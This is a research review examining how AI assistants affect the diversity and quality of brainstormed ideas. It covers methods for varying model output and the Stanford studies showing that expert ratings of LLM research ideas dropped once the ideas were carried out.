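Suppose a company runs ten sessions and each team submits one idea. If six teams propose nearly the same desk organiser, the company has only five distinct ideas. If idea quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten ideas is on average 1.54 SD above the mean, and the best of five is 1.16 SD above it. An assistant would therefore have to raise average quality by 0.38 SD to make up for the repetition. The gain in purchase intent in the Wharton study, 0.5 to 0.8 SD, would be enough, but the estimated gain of 0.147 SD for pairs at Procter & Gamble would not.

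The company also has less protection against bad luck. If each distinct idea has a 20 percent chance of succeeding in the market, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent with ten ideas but only 67 percent with five. Each of the five would need a 36 percent chance of success to bring that figure back to 89 percent.

An average similarity score can hide this problem. If the six organisers have a similarity of 0.85 with one another and every other pair has 0.22, the average over all 45 pairs is 0.43, the same as for GPT-4 with six examples. Ten loosely related products with no duplicates could have the same average but would be worth more, so a company should also count its distinct ideas.

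In a similar case studied by Deng and colleagues, the first ideas of ten people covered 9.0 different combinations of categories on average, and those from ten GPT-4o sessions covered 6.0. Ideas from gpt-5.6-sol, a newer OpenAI model, were even less varied. The ideas were sorted in three ways, so ten identical ideas would fall into three categories in total. The first ideas from ten gpt-5.6-sol sessions fell into 4.2 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people.

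### When people use the same assistant

Those ideas came straight from a model, but a team can change, combine or reject what an assistant suggests. An exchange in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* is closer to the prediction about teams because people wrote the answers, although they worked alone. In 2024, Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung reported experiments where people solved everyday creative problems with ChatGPT, with a web search or without help. Each person submitted one idea, and outside raters judged the ideas written with ChatGPT more creative. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues, in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, put the effects at 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations across six experiments with GPT-3.5.

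Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, reanalysed these answers as a set. One task was to invent a toy using a fan and a brick. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*, 6 percent of the ideas from people using ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100 percent of those from people without it. Nine people using ChatGPT independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The toy task is an extreme case, but ChatGPT significantly reduced diversity in 37 of 45 comparisons. One experiment showed no clear drop, perhaps because its task left little room for variety.

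Terwiesch and colleagues, citing Lee and Chung's reply, acknowledge that the original experiments used everyday problems and measured individual creativity, not the diversity of a group's ideas. The two findings are compatible, because overlap between people's ideas hurts a company that collects a hundred suggestions but not someone who needs one gift idea.

Some of the overlap came from the users, many of whom typed similar prompts, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A team of engineers and nurses might ask more varied questions. In the timing experiment by Huang and colleagues, early access to an assistant did not make teams' submissions significantly more alike. Access to outside knowledge does not necessarily make ideas more alike either. *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap* (Axios, 2025) reports that people who combined their own ideas with web searches had the most unique concepts. A search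 returns many sources, and each person can follow different ones.

### Ways to make the ideas more varied

Terwiesch and colleagues tried to make AI ideas as varied as the students' ideas, which had a diversity score of 0.773. The table shows how much of the gap each method closed. The baseline is the original GPT-4 in the first two rows and GPT-4o, whose ideas were already more varied, in the rest.

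| Method | Before | After | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model | 0.585 | 0.756 | 91% |
| Mix ideas from four vendors' models | 0.585 | 0.763 | 95% |
| Give the model random student personas | 0.679 | 0.757 | 83% |
| Take the problem from a student's idea, and have the model find a new solution | 0.679 | 0.739 | 64% |
| Add random design constraints | 0.679 | 0.735 | 60% |
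| Use a step-by-step prompt | 0.679 | 0.698 | 20% |
| Put a Shakespeare sonnet before the prompt | 0.679 | 0.686 | 7% |
| Ask twice for bolder versions | 0.679 | 0.575 | Gap doubled |
| Start a new session for each idea | 0.679 | 0.452 | Gap more than tripled |

The last row matters most for companies with several teams. Within one session, a model has access to its earlier ideas and can avoid repeating them. It has no access to ideas from separate sessions, so it keeps returning to its most likely answers. Ten teams using ten private chats will therefore tend to get similar ideas unless they bring different questions and knowledge.

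#### Newer models and several vendors

Newer models often produced more diverse ideas, but not reliably. The least diverse list came from o3-mini, which filled it with desk organisers. That model came out in January 2025, almost two years after the original GPT-4. The newest model in the comparison dates from February 2025, but the results for gpt-5.6-sol suggest that later progress has not solved the problem.

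The mixed pool contained 25 ideas from each of four models and did not differ significantly from the students' pool (p = 0.092). It was only slightly more diverse than the best of the four models alone (0.763 versus 0.756). Mixing mainly saves a company from having to find out which model is best.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0, the setting of the Regensburg software, reduced GPT-4o's diversity from 0.679 to 0.618.

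#### Personas and step-by-step prompts

Deng and colleagues suggest that personas help because they change where an LLM starts. People start from different places because each person knows a different small part of what humanity knows. An LLM combines everyone's texts, so its sessions all tend to start from the same place. Personas of randomly chosen ordinary people, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, worked better for this purpose than those of famous fitness entrepreneurs, with 208 combinations against 164. This advantage was smaller with gpt-5.6-sol.

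People and models both tend to stay close to their first ideas, and an ordinary persona made GPT-4o do this even more. A step-by-step prompt counteracts this by asking for ten short ideas, then for changes that make them bolder and more different, and then for full descriptions. In samples of 83 sessions, this prompt raised the number of combinations from 85 to 152, and to 240 when used with ordinary personas. By comparison, 83 people covered 196 combinations. Similar steps did not help people, who covered 184 combinations when they followed them.

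The choice of persona matters. In the Wharton tests, a varied set of realistic students worked better than near-identical business students, time travellers or a sentient cloud. In the data from Boussioux and colleagues, random personas made GPT-4's ideas more alike in all four comparisons. For one set of problems, average similarity rose from 0.465 to 0.560. Explicitly asking for different ideas may be safer. In an earlier working paper, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2023) found that asking GPT-4 to depart from its previous answers made its solutions more novel without reducing their value.

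#### Larger pools

Because AI ideas cost almost nothing, a company can also ask for many more of them. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance, defined as 1 minus similarity, from each student idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea. When they increased the pool from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling at 1,000. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell from 0.762 but was still 0.711. The researchers describe the larger pool as approaching human-level coverage, but they do not report how closely a second group of students would match the first, so it is hard to say how close the pool came. The company would also have to pick the best of the 1,000 ideas, and teams often choose poorly even from five.

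Neither the Wharton researchers nor Deng and colleagues had customers or experts rate the more varied ideas, so these tests of diversity don't show whether those ideas were as good. They may have been worse. The further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 proposed, the lower its purchase intent, by about 3 points for every 0.1 of distance. GPT-4's ideas seem to have stayed close to what customers already like, so prompting a model for less familiar ideas could reduce its lead in quality.

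## The research-idea studies: whether expert ratings survive execution

Nearly all the experiments so far end with judges rating ideas that nobody has built. Two Stanford University studies together compare ratings of research ideas before and after execution. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), experts rated an LLM's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), researchers spent about 100 hours each carrying out LLM and human ideas. When new reviewers scored the results, the LLM's ideas no longer scored higher on any measure.

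The studies test how well expert ratings of a proposal predict what happens when someone carries it out. Most of the team experiments rely on such ratings. Nobody in these studies worked in a team, so they do not show whether an assistant helps teams.

### Rating the proposals

All the ideas were about prompting, which means finding instructions that get better answers from a language model without retraining it. They covered seven topics, including social bias, computer code and mathematics. Forty-nine researchers, most of them doctoral students, each had ten days to write one proposal. Each earned $300, and the five whose proposals were rated highest each received another $1,000.

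The competing ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. For each topic, it looked up related papers, generated 4,000 ideas and removed near-duplicates, which left only about 200. It then compared these in pairs and ranked them by number of wins. One of the study's authors made a separate selection by hand.

Si and colleagues controlled presentation more strictly than most of the team experiments did. Every proposal followed the same template, and an LLM rewrote them all in one style. In a small test, experts trying to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right only half the time. The AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words to the human proposals' 902.

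Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 blind reviews, with scores from 1 to 10. The table shows the averages for the 49 ideas in each group.

| | Human | LLM | LLM, selected by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

The LLM's ideas scored 0.76 points higher than the human ideas on novelty, or 0.57 SD (p = 0.03). Their overall score was only 0.14 points higher, or 0.63 when a person had selected the ideas, and neither difference was significant. The human ideas could also have been stronger. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought up their idea for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43 percent of their past ideas, so it was fairly typical.

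The reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would predict. Si and colleagues split them into halves and found that both halves put the same ideas near the top or the bottom 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For finished papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference, the figure was 72 percent. Overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement but only 0.10 with feasibility, so a proposal could do well even if reviewers doubted it could be carried out.

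### Carrying out the ideas

For the second study, 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the LLM's. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a human or the LLM had produced it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change details, such as which data to use, but not the proposed method. Afterwards, 58 reviewers wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and the code.

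| | Human, before | Human, after | Fall | LLM, before | LLM, after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | –0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.98 |

Scores for the LLM's ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. In effectiveness, the LLM's ideas went from 1.17 points ahead to 0.66 points behind. That deficit was not significant, and the 95 percent interval implied by its p-value runs from about 1.7 points behind to 0.4 points ahead. The study shows that the LLM's ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse than the human ones. Si and colleagues find significant deficits in effectiveness, excitement and overall quality when they treat all 181 reviews as independent.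 But reviews of the same project are not independent, so this analysis makes the same error as the Regensburg tests.

The fall in novelty scores is odd, because a disappointing result does not make a method less original. Reviewers may have noticed similar earlier work once they read a full paper. They may also have marked novelty down because the project disappointed them overall. Changes in a project's novelty score correlated at 0.81 with changes in its overall score, which fits the second explanation. If that explanation is right, novelty ratings partly measure a judge's general impression.

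### Why the LLM's ideas fell further

Poor execution is an unlikely cause. The researchers who received AI ideas had published about as many papers as the others and knew their topics slightly better, although they worked fewer hours (94 on average, compared with 113). Reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same score for following the original idea.

The researchers' changes to the ideas also explain little of the larger drop in scores for the LLM's ideas. They made about three changes per project in both groups, all to experimental details. In six projects based on the LLM's ideas, they replaced a planned human evaluation with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of these proposals had promised ratings from native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer had singled out as a possible major contribution. When Si and colleagues excluded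 these six projects, scores for the LLM's ideas still fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure.

Si and colleagues think the main reason is that reviewers had more evidence after the ideas were carried out. Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work. With results, reviewers could point out that the method barely beat a simpler one, that it needed too much computing or that the paper left out obvious comparisons.

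Chance probably exaggerated how much further ratings of the LLM's ideas fell than ratings of the human ones after the ideas were carried out. In the first study, the LLM's ideas led by 0.4 to 0.5 points in expected effectiveness, depending on who had selected them. Among the ideas that researchers later carried out, the lead was 1.17 points. If the extra 0.7 or 0.8 points came from lucky ratings, they would have vanished in any second round of reviews, even if nobody had carried out the ideas. Without those points, the LLM's ideas would still have lost about a point more than the human ones. Having new reviewers score some of the original proposals again would have measured the effect of chance directly.

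Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 did not finish. Si and colleagues ended one project because the idea was too vague and attributed the other cases to personal reasons. But people may give up more easily on an idea that isn't working, so some of the weakest projects could be missing from either group.

### How well expert ratings predict results

If expert ratings are useful, ideas that score well as proposals should also tend to score well after execution. For effectiveness, the correlation between the two scores was 0.17 among the LLM's ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. For overall quality, the correlations were –0.09 and 0.16, respectively. These figures are very uncertain because there were so few projects. The 95 percent interval for the 0.17 correlation runs from about –0.25 to 0.54, so expert ratings could be useless or moderately informative.

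This matters for the timing experiment by Huang and colleagues, where the value of a larger pool of ideas depended on how well teams could judge them. With perfect ratings, the two top-rated ideas out of 20 would be 1.64 SD better than average, but they would be only 0.33 SD better if ratings correlated at 0.2 with results.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked experts the simpler question of which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests. The majority of a panel of five was right for 22 of 45 pairs (49 percent), about the same as chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and could search for papers was right for 29. This seven-pair lead is small, but the model was also right for 77 percent of a larger set of 1,585 pairs. Models without this training did no better than chance. *Teaching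 Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 77.1 percent accuracy for a much smaller model after similar training. Few companies could train a model this way, because they would need thousands of past product ideas with known results.

### Product ideas that reached the market

Ratings of product ideas seem to predict outcomes better than ratings of research ideas do. In *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich compared ratings of original idea descriptions with later sales at Quirky, a company that developed household products from ideas submitted by its online community. *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?* (Bettencourt, 2017), a summary of the study, gives the sample as 160 products. Ideas whose average consumer rating was one standard deviation higher sold about 50 percent more.

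Consumers predicted sales better than product experts, and panels of only 20 consumers gave reliable predictions. This supports the Wharton studies, in which about 20 potential customers rated each idea, but is less encouraging for Regensburg, where three experts were the judges. Quirky developed only the ideas it liked best, so nobody knows how the rejected ones would have sold. The ideas also came from people, so the study cannot show whether customers overrate AI ideas in particular.

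Experts can judge ideas well under the right conditions. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, compared forecasts for 559 inventions with their outcomes. Analysts at a Canadian advice service made the forecasts. They rated each idea on 37 criteria and could consult a large archive of earlier reviews. They ranked the ideas accurately by their chance of reaching the market, but their estimates of that chance were too optimistic and too extreme. These analysts had much more experience judging new products than the students and recent graduates who rated the Procter & Gamble proposals.

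The kind of expert matters too. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) describes research by Berg in which people who create new work were more likely than managers to rank the best idea first.

### The preference for longer proposals

Judges may also reward length. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 blind comparisons between research proposals from different AI systems. The table shows how often the experts preferred the longer proposal when the two systems had similar ratings.

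| Criterion | Longer proposal preferred |
|---|---|
| Specificity | 58.7% |
| Feasibility | 56.5% |
| Overall quality | 55.8% |
| Significance | 55.6% |
| Novelty | 52.8% |

Systems that scored well for overall quality also tended to score well for specificity, and these two criteria were especially closely linked. Neither result proves that judges were wrong to prefer longer text, since extra words can contain a better plan. Systems with "similar ratings" could also differ by up to 100 points, a gap at which the stronger system should win about 64 percent of the time. If stronger systems write longer proposals, this gap alone would produce some preference for length.

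Experiments with product ideas provide better evidence that length itself affects ratings. Kornish and Jones (2021), in *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, found that longer descriptions received higher creativity ratings in all nine sets of ideas they examined, with an average correlation of 0.34, compared with only 0.14 for purchase intent. When they then ran experiments with short and long versions of the same idea, the longer versions got higher ratings, apparently because they made the idea seem more complex (George Mason University, *When It Comes to Innovation, More Is More*, 2022). Kornish and Jones recommend giving all descriptions the same length or adjusting the scores for length.

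Of Dean and colleagues' criteria, completeness is the most exposed to this problem, because a longer text can cover more. Implicational explicitness comes next. The effect on clarity is less certain, because padding can also make a text harder to follow. Implementability is at some risk, because the experts preferred longer proposals when they judged feasibility. Originality seems less exposed with expert judges than with the general public.

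Reviewers who rate an idea's effectiveness before anyone has built it are predicting how well it will work, and the Stanford reviewers' predictions for the LLM's ideas were far too high. In Regensburg, the gain in effectiveness was uncertain even without this problem, so the ratings there are weak evidence that the assisted teams' ideas would have worked better in practice.

### From prompting methods to product sessions

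A prompting method succeeds if it beats other methods on a test, while a product also needs a price, a way to reach customers and people who want it. Product teams can change an idea while they develop it, which the Stanford rules did not allow. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, traced eight research projects and found that a specific result or earlier paper led to the decisive change in each. A company that revises its ideas in this way might lose less from a weak first version than the Stanford scores suggest.

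Human teammates could also catch problems before submitting a proposal. An engineer at Procter & Gamble, for example, may know at once that a material is too expensive. But employees who used AI there were worse at choosing among their ideas than pairs who worked without it, so it is unclear how much of the overrating a team would correct.

To find out, a company could build simple prototypes from a random sample of proposals by teams with and without an assistant, and have customers rate them blind. It would need about 63 prototypes from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations.

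#### Newer models

Current models are far stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but nobody seems to have repeated the second Stanford study with them. Two 2026 studies compared AI research with human research in other ways, and both found the AI research weaker, but their explanations differ. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), which covers economics, attributes 71 percent of the gap to the ideas and 29 percent to their execution. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals from six models with human papers and finds that the quality gap lies mainly in execution. That comparison favours the humans, who had the chance to improve their ideas after seeing results.

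AI systems can also carry out some research ideas. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) cites newer work by Si and others in which a system tested its ideas automatically and used the results to search for better ones, outperforming the methods they compared it with. Researchers have less need for expert forecasts when they can test ideas this easily, but testing a home-care service would still take months and require real patients.
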